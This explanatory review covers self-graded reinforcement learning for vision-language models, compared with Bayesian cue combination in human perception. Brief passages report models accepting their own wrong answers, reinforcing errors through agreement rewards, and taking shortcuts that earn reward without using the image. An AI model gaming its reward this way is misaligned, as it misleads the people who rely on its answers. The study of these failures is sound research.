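# Self-graded training and the balance between a model's priors and its evidence

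## How a model comes to grade its own outputs

Self-rewarding training is a form of reinforcement learning in which an AI model learns from rewards it assigns to its own outputs. In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the model, for instance from a human rater or an answer key.

A model that grades its own answers might reinforce its mistakes. In *FREAK*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,786 realistic images. They generated each image as an ordinary scene, then edited one detail to contradict common knowledge. One image shows a rickshaw with three tires. *Evidence-RL* (2026) reports that when three vision-language models (models that take in images and text together) were asked how many tires it had, all three answered two, the usual number for a rickshaw. Suppose one of these models is in training, and the procedure asks it whether "two" was right.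 If the model marks the answer correct, it receives a reward that makes "two" more likely next time, even though the third tire affected neither the answer nor the mark.

The self-marking is a plausible supposition, since *Evidence-RL* reports only the answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models re-judge their own answers to questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own than one from another model. Medical images are a hard case, and the five models that the team also tested on everyday images accepted wrong answers less often there, by 22 to 34 percentage points.

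A model's *prior* is what it expects the answer to be before it sees the evidence. The *evidence* is the case-specific input that bears on the answer, such as an image, a passage or a reference answer. When does training on self-assigned rewards make a model rely more on its prior and less on the evidence?

The underlying weakness is common. People answered 86.71% of the *FREAK* questions correctly, while the best model Yin and colleagues tested, from the 2025 generation, scored about 45%. Newer models still have this weakness. In *BaseRSI* (November 2026), a vision-language model was shown an Audi badge with five rings and answered four in all ten runs. In its reasoning, it named the brand first and then counted to four, the number of rings in the real logo. Four closed-source models did better on the same badge but were right in only 9 of 21 runs.

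### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy. Many of the methods at issue here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of the field, set out how it works:

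1. The policy answers the same question several times, which gives a group of rollouts.
2. A scoring rule assigns each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

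Training caps how far the model's probabilities can move in each update and penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference copy of itself.

The scoring rule determines which answer the update favors. Suppose that six of eight rollouts on the rickshaw say "two" and two say "three", which is correct. If an answer key gives the correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25. Each "three" then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each "two" about −0.58, so the update favors "three". If the reward is instead 1 for agreeing with the majority, each "two" gets +0.58 and each "three" gets −1.73. Only step 2 has changed, but the rest of the loop now reinforces the wrong answer as effectively as it did the right one.

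Rewards are compared only within a group, so a group in which every rollout earns the same reward provides no training signal. If all eight rollouts had answered "two", the majority rule would have given each a reward of 1, and every advantage would have been zero. An agreement reward therefore trains the policy only on questions where its answers still differ. On some of these, the policy might otherwise have come to favor the evidence over its prior.

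### Why developers want rewards from inside the model

A *verifiable reward* comes from an outside check, such as a known answer or a program that runs. This works well in mathematics and coding, but as Yang and colleagues point out, every new task needs its own answer or test. Experts are expensive, and an open-ended task such as creative writing may have several good answers and no automatic check. Images pose a similar problem because there is no easy test for a visual answer comparable to running code. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add that some kinds of data, such as a company's private documents, are plentiful but have hardly any labels.

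A *self-assigned reward* needs no labels, because the procedure computes it from the policy's own judgment, confidence or agreement with itself. Training on such a reward can improve accuracy. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on geometry problems with the answers withheld. Average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 37.9%, about the same as the 37.7% that ordinary GRPO reached with the answers supplied. On two other training sets, the labeled version scored 0.5 and 0.7 points higher. A developer with a million unlabeled images might reasonably accept that gap to avoid labeling them.

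An answer key doesn't show whether a model used the evidence, either. *Evidence-RL* describes two rollouts that both correctly answer "4" to a question about a car's wheels. In one, the model reasons that a sedan has two wheels in front and two behind. In the other, it looks at the car and finds one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare. Both answers match the key and earn the same reward, although in the first the model took a *shortcut*, a way of reaching the rewarded answer without using the evidence the question is about.

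The same work states this as a small theorem. If a reward depends only on the question and the text of the answer, then once those are fixed, it carries no information about whether the policy used the image, and a more capable judge would not help. The theorem applies exactly to a judge that reads only text. It seems to fit agreement rewards less well, because the other rollouts came from a policy that received the image as input. The image can therefore affect the reward, but only through the policy's own reading of it.

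### Three families of self-assigned reward

Tan and colleagues sort self-assigned rewards by where the number comes from: a judging step, agreement among rollouts, or the policy's confidence.

The most direct method is to ask for a written grade. The policy receives a second prompt that contains the question and its own answer, and it replies with a score or a verdict. A model in this role is called a *judge*. The verdict can also be a probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which studies confidence rather than training, asks a model whether its answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. If "True" is nine times as likely as "False", the score is 0.9. A judge has an advantage over the other two families because it can look at the image again if the prompt includes it. However, self-written grades tend to be generous.

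Agreement rewards need no second prompt. The procedure samples a group of rollouts, extracts their final answers and rewards each rollout according to how many others reached the same answer. In the soft version, the reward is the fraction of the group that gave that answer, so in the rickshaw example "two" gets 0.75 and "three" gets 0.25. The hard version gives 1 to the most common answer and 0 to the rest. When the group contains only two distinct answers, both versions give identical advantages after GRPO's normalization, but they can differ once a third answer appears. Both versions reward a wrong answer as much as a correct one if the same number of rollouts agree on it.

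A confidence reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities for the words it produces. One variant rewards a high total log-probability for the rollout. Another rewards low *entropy*, meaning that at each step the policy concentrated its probability on a few possible next words. Yang and colleagues report that this helps only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence is correlated with being correct. The second condition may fail for the rickshaw question.

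Methods often combine the families. Wu and colleagues multiply the soft agreement reward by a bounded factor from a judge, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The judge scores correctness, reasoning quality and grounding in the image.

### Where the idea came from and who uses it

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces self-grading back to reward models that learned from human comparisons of answers. AI systems then began to supply some of those comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticized and revised its own answers according to a list of written principles, and AI preferences replaced human ones in training for harmlessness.

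*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on its own grades. As Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them as a judge, and trains on the resulting pairs of a better and a worse response. The improved model then starts the next round. The hope was that the model would get better at judging as it got better at answering. Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure on a 7-billion-parameter model and compared its written grades with the preferences implicit in its own training objective. The two disagreed on about half the pairs, as often as they would by chance. So "the model's own judgment" can mean quite different things depending on how one extracts it.

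Agreement and confidence rewards spread in 2025, and by August 2026 a survey by Yang and colleagues listed dozens of variants. Papers from 2026 apply self-assigned rewards well beyond text. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) trains an image generator without an external critic, by rewarding reasoning that makes a target image more predictable to a frozen copy of the model. The target image is outside evidence, so the reward doesn't depend only on the model's own judgment. For agents, which act over many steps, *StraTA* (2026) has the policy flag its own faulty steps and adds that signal, with a small weight, to a reward for the actual outcome. In *DRACO* (2026), the policy replaces GPT-5.4 as the judge of its own training runs. It applies a given scoring rubric nearly as well as GPT-5.4 but doesn't do the judge's other two jobs well. These are all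 research systems, so they don't show how much of the training of commercial models works this way.

### Three things called a "prior"

Papers in this area use the word "prior" for at least three things, and the rickshaw pulls them apart.

One is *stored knowledge*, the facts and associations held in a model's parameters, which the papers call parametric knowledge. It is large and loosely organized. For example, a model may well have stored both that a hand-pulled rickshaw has two wheels and that a motorized one has three.

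Another sense of "prior" is the answer the model would give without the evidence. In the rickshaw example, it is the probability the model gives each answer when asked how many tires the rickshaw has without seeing the picture. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) measures a model's prior this way, as its preference between two candidate answers when it has only the question. Stored knowledge influences this preference, but the preference is specific to one question and can be expressed as a number. This sense matches the one in probability theory, and it is what "prior" means here when used without a qualifier.

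Wu and colleagues call the policy's agreement with itself a "training prior", but they compute it from rollouts generated with the image as input. This measure of the policy's current confidence already combines expectation with evidence, so in probability theory it would be called a posterior.

The distinction matters because self-assigned rewards depend on the model's confidence. An agreement reward strengthens the most common answer, regardless of why it is common. If six of the eight rollouts had counted the tires and said "three", the same majority rule would have reinforced the counting. Whether self-rewarding training strengthens the prior therefore depends on where the policy's confidence came from.

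### Log-odds, and when following the prior is right

We can compare the influence of the prior with that of the evidence by measuring both in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Log-odds are zero when the answers are equally likely, positive when the first is more likely, and negative when the second is. They are convenient because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up.

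Suppose that without the picture, a model assigns "two" nine times the probability of "three". Its prior log-odds for "two" are $\ln 9$, or about +2.20. Suppose also that the picture is clear, and is 20 times as probable if there are three tires as if there are two. Adding this evidence, $-\ln 20$ or about −3.00, brings the log-odds to −0.80. That is a 31% probability for "two", so the model should answer "three".

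Barua and colleagues let a model deviate from this ideal by multiplying each source's contribution by a *weight*, which measures how far the source actually moves the answer. With one source of evidence $e$, a weight $\beta$ and a prior $\pi_0$, the final log-odds are $\pi_0 + \beta e$. A weight of 1 leaves the evidence unchanged. The table applies this formula to the invented numbers above and adds a blurred picture that favors "three" by only 2 to 1.

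| Picture | Weight on picture | Prior | Picture's contribution | Total | Probability of "two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | +2.20 | −3.00 | −0.80 | 31% |
| Clear | 0.5 | +2.20 | −1.50 | +0.70 | 67% |
| Blurred | 1 | +2.20 | −0.69 | +1.50 | 82% |

In the last two rows the model answers "two". With the blurred picture, this is the correct inference even though the answer is wrong, because a poor picture should not overturn a strong expectation. With the clear picture at half weight, it is a fault, because the model gives the evidence less weight than its *reliability*, or precision, warrants. This is the fault discussed throughout, and a wrong answer that matches the prior is not enough to show that a model has it.

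Models shift toward their priors as evidence gets worse, as they should. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) put expectations about an object's color in conflict with images in which the color evidence weakened in steps. In five of six models, the prior's influence grew from 6–12% of a neutral baseline on clean images to 10–36% at the fourth level of degradation.

Training can also make a model rely too little on its priors. Some items in ScienceQA, a science test, come with a blank image. In one, the model must choose whether the mass of a cement truck is 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model in *Evidence-RL* chose 20 tons. After training that rewarded reliance on the image, the model replied that it could not tell from the image, and was marked wrong.

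The Audi badge looks like a case of underweighting. *BaseRSI* raised the number of image tokens (the units in which the model takes in a picture) on the logo from 21 to 84, and the model still answered four in all five runs. Changing the model's counting procedure changed its answer to five.

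## How human observers weigh sources of different reliability

To say that a source is underweighted, as with the Audi badge, we need a standard for how much weight it deserves. Research on human perception provides one. Researchers there call each source of information about a quantity a *cue*. They have worked out how an ideal observer would combine cues that differ in precision, and have tested how close people come to that ideal.

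### The rule for two estimates

Suppose someone judges the height of a block by looking at it and by feeling it. Sight gives an estimate $x_1$ and touch gives $x_2$. Each is right on average, but they scatter around the true height with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and their errors are independent. A weighted average of the two is

$$\hat{x} = w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$$

This is right on average for any $w$, so the only question is how much it scatters. Its variance is $w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w\sigma_1^2 = (1-w)\sigma_2^2$, and therefore

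$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

The best weight for each source is thus proportional to its reliability, which is one over its variance. With these weights, the variance of the combined estimate is $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, which is smaller than either source's variance. The reliabilities add, so even a poor source helps a little.

If sight gives an estimate of 55 mm with a variance of 1 and touch gives 60 mm with a variance of 4, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate is 56 mm, with a variance of 0.8. A plain average would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than sight alone.

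These weights are shares that sum to 1, unlike the multipliers on log-odds introduced earlier, which are ideally 1 for every source.

### Sight against touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people follow this rule. Four observers judged which of two virtual bars was taller, with one second for each bar. They saw a bar through stereo glasses, as a field of dots standing 30 mm out from its background. They felt it with finger and thumb through two force-feedback devices, with the hand hidden. To make sight less reliable, the experimenters shifted the dots randomly in depth, over a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 30 mm step.

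They began with each sense alone. Using a standard bar 55 mm tall, they measured how much taller another bar had to be before observers called it taller 84% of the time. For touch, this threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height, or 4.7 mm. For sight, it rose from 4% with clean dots to 20% with the noisiest. A threshold $T$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the underlying estimate, so these measurements predict the weight on sight before anyone uses both senses together:

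$$w_V = \frac{T_H^2}{T_V^2 + T_H^2}$$

$V$ stands for vision and $H$ for touch (haptics). The rounded thresholds give a visual weight of about 0.82 with clean dots and 0.15 with the noisiest dots.

Observers then compared pairs of bars using both sight and touch. The seen and felt heights of one bar could differ by 3 or 6 mm, while those of the other matched. The experimenters found the height at which the consistent bar seemed equal to the inconsistent one. For example, if a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems equal to a consistent bar of 57 mm, sight has a weight of 5/6.

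The measured weights were close to the predictions. As the noise increased, the matching height moved from the seen height toward the felt one. Thresholds were also lower with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount. This rules out observers using one sense on some trials and the other on the rest, because switching could produce the same average match but could not make their judgments less variable.

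Earlier experiments had found that sight could override touch almost completely. When people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular, they perceived a rectangle. On Ernst and Banks's account, vision dominates when it is much more reliable than touch, not because it has a special status. In their experiment, touch dominated once the visual dots were noisy enough.

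Observers received no feedback, and the noise level changed at random between trials, so they must have set their weights within the one-second presentation. Ernst and Banks suggest how the brain could set these weights without calculating a variance. A clear image produces a sharp peak of activity across neurons tuned to different heights, while a noisy image produces a broad hump. If the brain multiplies the visual and touch responses at each height, the combined peak falls closer to the sharper of the two.

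People also adjust the weight they give a cue when something other than visible noise changes its reliability. In Takahashi and Watt's *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* (2014), people felt objects with virtual pliers that changed how far the hand opened for an object of a given size. Different pliers made touch more or less precise, and the weight people gave to touch changed much as the rule predicts.

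### Testing the rule against its rivals

In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) compared three possibilities, since a good fit to one formula means less if another would fit as well: people rely only on the most reliable cue, average all the cues equally, or weight them by reliability. Without looking, 34 students held disks by the edge between thumb and index finger and judged which of two was larger. They had three cues to a disk's size: the gap between the fingers, and the dents that the edge made in the thumb and the index finger, since a smaller disk curves more sharply. The experimenters isolated each dent by having participants touch the disk with a single finger, and the gap by giving them hard thimbles.

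Optimal weighting, which is based on each cue's reliability, was the best fit for eight of 12 participants in the first experiment and eight of 11 in the second. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the gap was the most reliable cue, especially in the first experiment, and relying on it alone predicted much the same performance as optimal weighting. Among the participants classified as optimal, the average probability of that classification was only 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.61 in the second. When Allen and Goldreich simulated an experiment of this kind, their method misclassified as optimal 516 of 1,000 simulated observers who used only the best cue.

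The third experiment made the cues disagree. Participants compared round disks with oval pieces that they believed were round. For example, one piece was as wide as a disk with a 7 mm radius, but its sides curved like those of a disk with a 13 mm radius. For each millimeter that the experimenters added to a piece's half-width, they reduced its radius of curvature by the same amount. Someone who used only the gap would therefore feel the radius grow by 1 mm, while someone who averaged the gap and the two dents equally would feel it shrink by a third of a millimeter, because each dent would indicate a 1 mm decrease. On average, participants fell between these extremes, close to the prediction from their own single-cue reliabilities. Ten of the 11 participants fit the optimal model, with an average probability of 0.98, and the eleventh relied on the best cue alone.

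### The prior as another source

An expectation can enter the formula in the same way as sight or touch. Suppose blocks of this kind average 50 mm in height, with a variance of 4. The prior then acts like an estimate of 50 mm with a reliability of 0.25. Adding it to the earlier example gives

$$\frac{1 \times 55 + 0.25 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 50}{1 + 0.25 + 0.25} = 55.0 \text{ mm}$$

The last column of the table shows what happens when the observer wrongly takes the prior's variance to be 0.5, which raises the prior's assumed reliability to 2.

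| Source | Estimate | True variance | Correct weight | Weight with an overtrusted prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 55 mm | 1 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Touch | 60 mm | 4 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Prior | 50 mm | 4 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| **Combined estimate** | | | **55.0 mm** | **52.3 mm** |

The answer falls by 2.7 mm although the evidence is unchanged, and the observer becomes more confident. The observer now calculates a variance of 0.31 for the answer, but if the heights of blocks really have a variance of 4, the average squared error is about 1.63. Using sight alone would have been better, since its variance is 1.

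In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007), Körding, Beierholm and colleagues estimated people's mild prior expectation that lights and sounds come from straight ahead. They modeled this prior as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12.3°, and estimated the standard deviation of sensory noise at 2.1° for vision and 9.2° for hearing. By the formula, the prior should get 3% of the weight when someone locates a light and 36% when they locate a sound.

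Later work supports this only in part. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people 3,000 trials each. Participants' estimates of a light's position shifted further toward the center as the light became less reliable, as the formula predicts, but their estimates of the position of sounds heard alone did not shift this way. The best-fitting prior also had a narrower peak and broader tails than a bell curve, and sensory noise increased with distance from the center. The simple formula is therefore an approximation, even for tasks that suit it well.

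### Sources that share their errors

The rule also assumes that errors are independent. If two estimates have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. Averaging two estimates that each have a variance of 4 therefore gives a variance of 2 if their errors are independent and 3.6 if the correlation is 0.8. If the correlation is 1, the variance is still 4, because the second estimate repeats the first.

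An observer who overlooks the correlation gives the pair too much weight. Suppose a third, independent source also has a variance of 4. The correlated pair should get 53% of the total weight, but an observer who assumes all three sources are independent gives it 67%.

An extreme case is an observer who treats their own conclusion as new evidence. The conclusion adds no information to the original sources, so counting it makes the observer more confident than those sources justify. In the worked example, this would double the apparent reliability of the answer from 1.5 to 3.

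### Learning how reliable a source is

Some sources are visibly unreliable, such as a noisy field of dots. Others look precise every time but are wrong by varying amounts, which an observer can discover only from a record of their errors.

Gibo, Mugge and Abbink (2017), in *Trust in haptic assistance*, gave ten people a source of this second type. Participants moved a handle toward a hidden target on a curved wall. Six dots scattered around the target gave a visual hint. The handle also guided the hand, but along a path that missed the target by a random distance on each trial (standard deviation 1 cm). After every reach, the screen showed where the target had been.

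People gave the dots an average weight of 0.47 when the dots were tightly grouped and 0.14 when they were widely scattered. Gibo and colleagues tested whether people had also learned from the handle's past errors by comparing the measured weights with two sets of predictions. Predictions that included the error history correlated with the measured weights at 0.71, compared with 0.23 for predictions based only on how precisely people perceived each cue in the moment.

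The learning was incomplete. With tightly grouped dots, the average errors for each cue alone imply a visual weight of about 0.76, but participants gave vision a weight of 0.47. Gibo and colleagues suggest that the dots looked uncertain because they lay in six different directions, while the handle pushed in only one direction and so seemed more reliable than it was. They add that the cues may not have been independent, because seeing the dots could have helped people interpret the push.

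Participants could learn the handle's errors because they saw the true target. Suppose instead an observer measures each source's error by its distance from their own combined answer, which was 52.3 mm with the overtrusted prior. The prior then appears to be off by 2.3 mm, sight by 2.7 mm and touch by 7.7 mm, so it looks like the best source. But if the block is 55 mm tall, the prior was off by 5 mm and sight was exactly right.

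This problem arises with any two sources that disagree. If their estimates are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the first has weight $w$, the combined answer lies $(1-w)|x_1-x_2|$ from the first and $w|x_1-x_2|$ from the second, so the more heavily weighted source always seems more accurate. If the observer treats these distances as errors and resets the weights by the usual rule, in inverse proportion to squared error, each round squares the ratio between the weights. A source that starts with 60% of the weight goes to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it is the better one.

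That is a deliberately crude learner, and a better one would allow for its own influence on the answer. But even an ideal learner cannot tell which of two independent sources is less reliable from their disagreement alone, because the variance of their difference, $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$, would be the same if the two variances were swapped. A third independent source can show which is less reliable. Gibo and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which two visual cues conflicted and touch consistently agreed with one of them. People came to give that cue more weight.

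Learning a prior raises the same problem. Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, describe a person in a noisy subway station who thinks they may have heard their name. In their model, the person's expectation $\nu$ of being called changes after each event:

$$\nu_{\text{new}} = \nu + \alpha (F - C)$$

Here $C$ is how strongly the person believes that someone called, $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and $F$ is 1 if someone really did call and 0 if not. If the person replaced $F$ with their own verdict, every false hearing would strengthen the expectation that helped to cause it. Buck and colleagues note that more sophisticated learning rules can work without true feedback, so the harm comes from treating a verdict as the outcome, not necessarily from lacking feedback.

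### When sources may concern different things

The sources so far have all estimated the same quantity, but sources don't always do so. A flash and a bang may come from one event or from two. If they come from two, averaging their positions would give the wrong position for both.

Körding and colleagues model an observer who considers both possibilities. The observer starts with a prior probability that the light and sound have a common cause, and updates it according to how far apart they seem. Writing $C=1$ for one cause and $C=2$ for two, the estimated position of the sound is

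$$\hat{s}_A = p(C{=}1 \mid x_V, x_A)\,\hat{s}_{1} + p(C{=}2 \mid x_V, x_A)\,\hat{s}_{2}$$

where $x_V$ and $x_A$ are the seen and heard positions. The estimate $\hat{s}_1$ combines light and sound by the reliability rule, while $\hat{s}_2$ leaves out the light. Both include the prior for location.

In their experiment, 19 people reported the positions of brief lights and sounds that came from five locations spanning 20°. The fitted prior probability that a light and a sound shared a cause averaged 0.28. With the average parameter values, a light and a sound that both seem to come from straight ahead have a 39% probability of sharing a cause. This falls to 31% if the sound seems to come from 10° to one side, 14% at 20° and 3% at 30°, so the light's influence on the sound fades gradually as the gap widens.

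The model explained 97% of the variance in people's responses with four parameters. A version that always combined the two signals predicted far too much influence of the light on the sound, and a version that never combined them predicted too little. Ernst and Banks could use the simpler rule of always combining signals because the conflicts in their experiment never exceeded 11% of the bar's height, and none of their observers noticed them.

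Greater precision can even reduce a source's influence. Umemura (2021), in *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction*, had eight people push or pull a stylus while a pyramid on a screen grew toward or away from them. The movement did not affect the depth they saw, although an earlier study had found an effect when a machine moved the hand. Umemura suggests that people sense active movements more precisely than passive ones, which makes a conflict with vision easier to detect. In a second experiment, shading left the depth ambiguous, and active movement did affect what people saw. The comparison between active and passive movement rests on two small groups from separate studies, so the explanation is tentative.

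An observer who overtrusts the prior, and who rejects sources that disagree too strongly with expectation, might also discard sight, the most reliable source available. In the worked example, sight and the prior differ by 5 mm, which is 2.2 standard deviations of their difference, given their true variances. If the observer takes the prior's variance to be 0.5, the same 5 mm becomes 4.1 standard deviations.

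### Strong priors and hallucination

A hallucination is a perception with no corresponding external stimulus. One theory is that people hallucinate when they give too much weight to a prior. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tested this by teaching 59 people to expect a tone whenever they saw a checkerboard. At first, a barely audible tone usually accompanied the checkerboard. Over 360 trials, the tone was more and more often fainter or absent.

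The researchers studied people who only heard voices, people who only had a psychotic illness, people with both and people with neither, so that they could separate hearing voices from having the illness. People in every group sometimes reported a tone when there was none. Those who heard voices in daily life did so more often and more confidently, whether or not they had a diagnosis. Brain regions that respond to real tones were more active during these false reports than when people correctly reported silence, which suggests that people were not merely guessing.

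Powers and colleagues then fitted a model with a parameter for the weight of the prior relative to the sensory evidence. This weight was higher in people who heard voices, again regardless of diagnosis. Psychotic illness was instead associated with a failure to recognize that the link between the checkerboard and the tone was changing.

*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) also reviews the theory that hallucinations come from priors that are too weak rather than too strong. People normally damp sensations that they can predict, including those they cause themselves. If someone fails to damp their own inner speech, it might seem to come from outside. Consistent with this, patients with schizophrenia who have more severe hallucinations damp predictable touch less. Comparisons of patients with healthy people are inconsistent, and *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is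 largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* (2024) reports that some find patients give priors too little weight. Both theories could be partly right if priors are too strong at some levels of perception and too weak at others.

Buck and colleagues object to how researchers have tested the strong-prior theory. Its main rival holds that people attach significance to irrelevant stimuli. Researchers usually study strong priors with perception tasks and the rival theory with reward tasks, so the results cannot show which is correct. Buck and colleagues also point out that someone may report a sound because they want it to be there. This desire biases their decision but need not affect what they hear.

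A high relative weight on the prior is not necessarily wrong. Under the reliability rule, people with poorer evidence should rely more on their priors, and Powers and colleagues found that people who heard voices were less able to tell tones from noise. Poorer evidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the difference in false reports remained after the researchers accounted for detection thresholds.

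Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, avoided this ambiguity by comparing two equally reliable priors. In an online experiment, 100 healthy adults listened to distorted words with an expectation that came either from their own guess about the word or from the experimenters. Both kinds of expectation were correct half the time, so by the reliability rule they should have had equal weight. People more prone to hallucinations, as measured by a questionnaire, were more influenced by their own guesses when these were wrong and made less use of the experimenters' suggestions when these were right.

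## How language and vision models weigh evidence against what they expect

We need to know how models weigh evidence when they are not grading themselves before we can ask how self-graded training changes that weighting. Researchers have adapted the method Ernst and Banks used on people. They give a model two sources that disagree, make one less reliable, and measure how far the answer moves.

### Separating the prior from each source

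Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 conflicts between an image and a passage of text. For example, a photograph shows a clear blue sky, a passage describes it as overcast and gray, and the question is "What color is the sky?" The questions come from DocVQA (scanned documents), VQAv2 (everyday photographs) and RealworldQA (real-world scenes). The aim is to see which answer the model favors and by how much, so neither counts as correct.

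They express this preference in log-odds, which are positive if the model favors the passage's answer, $a_T$, and negative if it favors the image's answer, $a_V$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing a passage $t$ and an image $v$ should be

$$\log\frac{P(a_T \mid t,v)}{P(a_V \mid t,v)} = \log\frac{P(t,v \mid a_T)}{P(t,v \mid a_V)} + \pi_0$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior log-odds. If the passage and the image are independent once we know the answer, the first term on the right splits into text evidence $e_T$ and image evidence $e_V$. Giving each a weight produces the full equation for the combined log-odds $s$:

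$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

The combined answer alone does not reveal these terms, so Barua and colleagues measure them by taking inputs away:

1. The question alone gives the prior, $\pi_0$.
2. The question with the passage gives a second preference. Subtracting $\pi_0$ leaves the text evidence, $e_T$.
3. The question with the image gives a third. Subtracting $\pi_0$ leaves the image evidence, $e_V$.
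4. The question with both gives $s$, and the weights are whatever values best predict it from the other three.

For example, suppose a model's log-odds for "gray" are −1 with the question alone, +3 with the passage and −3 with the photograph. The text evidence is then +4 and the image evidence −2. If both weights are 1, the combined log-odds are −1 + 4 − 2 = +1, which is a 73% probability of "gray". If the weights are 0.5 for text and 0.8 for the image, the combined log-odds are −1 + 2 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the probability falls to 35%.

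The equation has no separate term for reliability. A blurred photograph should produce a weaker preference by itself, so $e_V$ shrinks while $\beta_V$ can stay the same. The weight measures only whether a source moves the answer as much in combination as it does alone. A model that misreads an image will therefore have weak or misleading image evidence, but not necessarily a low weight on it. The Audi badge is probably an example of this, since the model miscounted the rings when it had no passage to weigh against the picture.

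### How well the equation fits

Barua and colleagues damaged the passage and the image independently. They replaced between 0 and 100% of the passage's words with random ones, at six levels, and blurred the image at six levels, which gave 36 conditions. They estimated the weights from the 11 conditions in which at most one source was damaged. Then they predicted the model's preferences in the other 25, using questions they had left out of the estimation.

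The equation explained 80–86% of the variance in preferences for three of the four open models, and 69% for the fourth, Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows whichever source is more decisive on its own explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, so the models seem to blend the sources rather than pick one. Fixing both weights at 1 reduced the explained variance by 14 to 32 points, so the weights are needed too. Adding a term that let the influence of the passage depend on the image explained at most 0.1 points more, which supports treating the two as independent.

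The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out parts of the image instead of blurring it, and instead of scrambling the passage, they rewrote it to support its answer less and less clearly. Weights from the original experiment predicted the new preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new data. This is good evidence that a model's weight is stable for a given type of question.

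These preferences come from the probabilities the models assigned to two supplied answers, not from free responses. When the models could reason before choosing between the same answers, their choices matched the measured preference 75–82% of the time, excluding cases where the order of the options changed the choice.

### Strong evidence and heavy weights

The passage usually states its answer outright, while the model has to work out the answer from the image. On undamaged inputs, average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as average image evidence for every model on every dataset. A model could therefore often follow the text without giving it any extra weight.

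Two of the models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave images more weight than text. Their weight on text was 0.56 to 0.68 times their weight on images. The table shows the contributions for Qwen3.5-4B, each calculated as the average evidence multiplied by its weight.

| Dataset | Text evidence | Text weight | Text contribution | Image evidence | Image weight | Image contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
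| DocVQA | +4.36 | 0.54 | +2.4 | −3.03 | 0.82 | −2.5 |
| VQAv2 | +6.13 | 0.43 | +2.6 | −3.01 | 0.76 | −2.3 |
| RealworldQA | +4.77 | 0.48 | +2.3 | −1.65 | 0.71 | −1.2 |

On scanned documents, the image and text contributions nearly cancel, and the model leans slightly toward the image. Real-world scenes provide only about half as much image evidence, so the model follows the text there, even though it still weights the image more heavily. Gemma3-4B follows the text more than this model does, and its weights are roughly equal or only modestly higher for text.

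Earlier researchers described vision-language models as having "blind faith in text". Much of that behavior may come from passages that provide strong evidence, rather than from models giving text a heavy weight. The distinction matters for correcting the behavior, because a model with weak image evidence needs to extract more information from the picture, while a model with a low image weight already extracts that information but uses less of it when it also has a passage to read.

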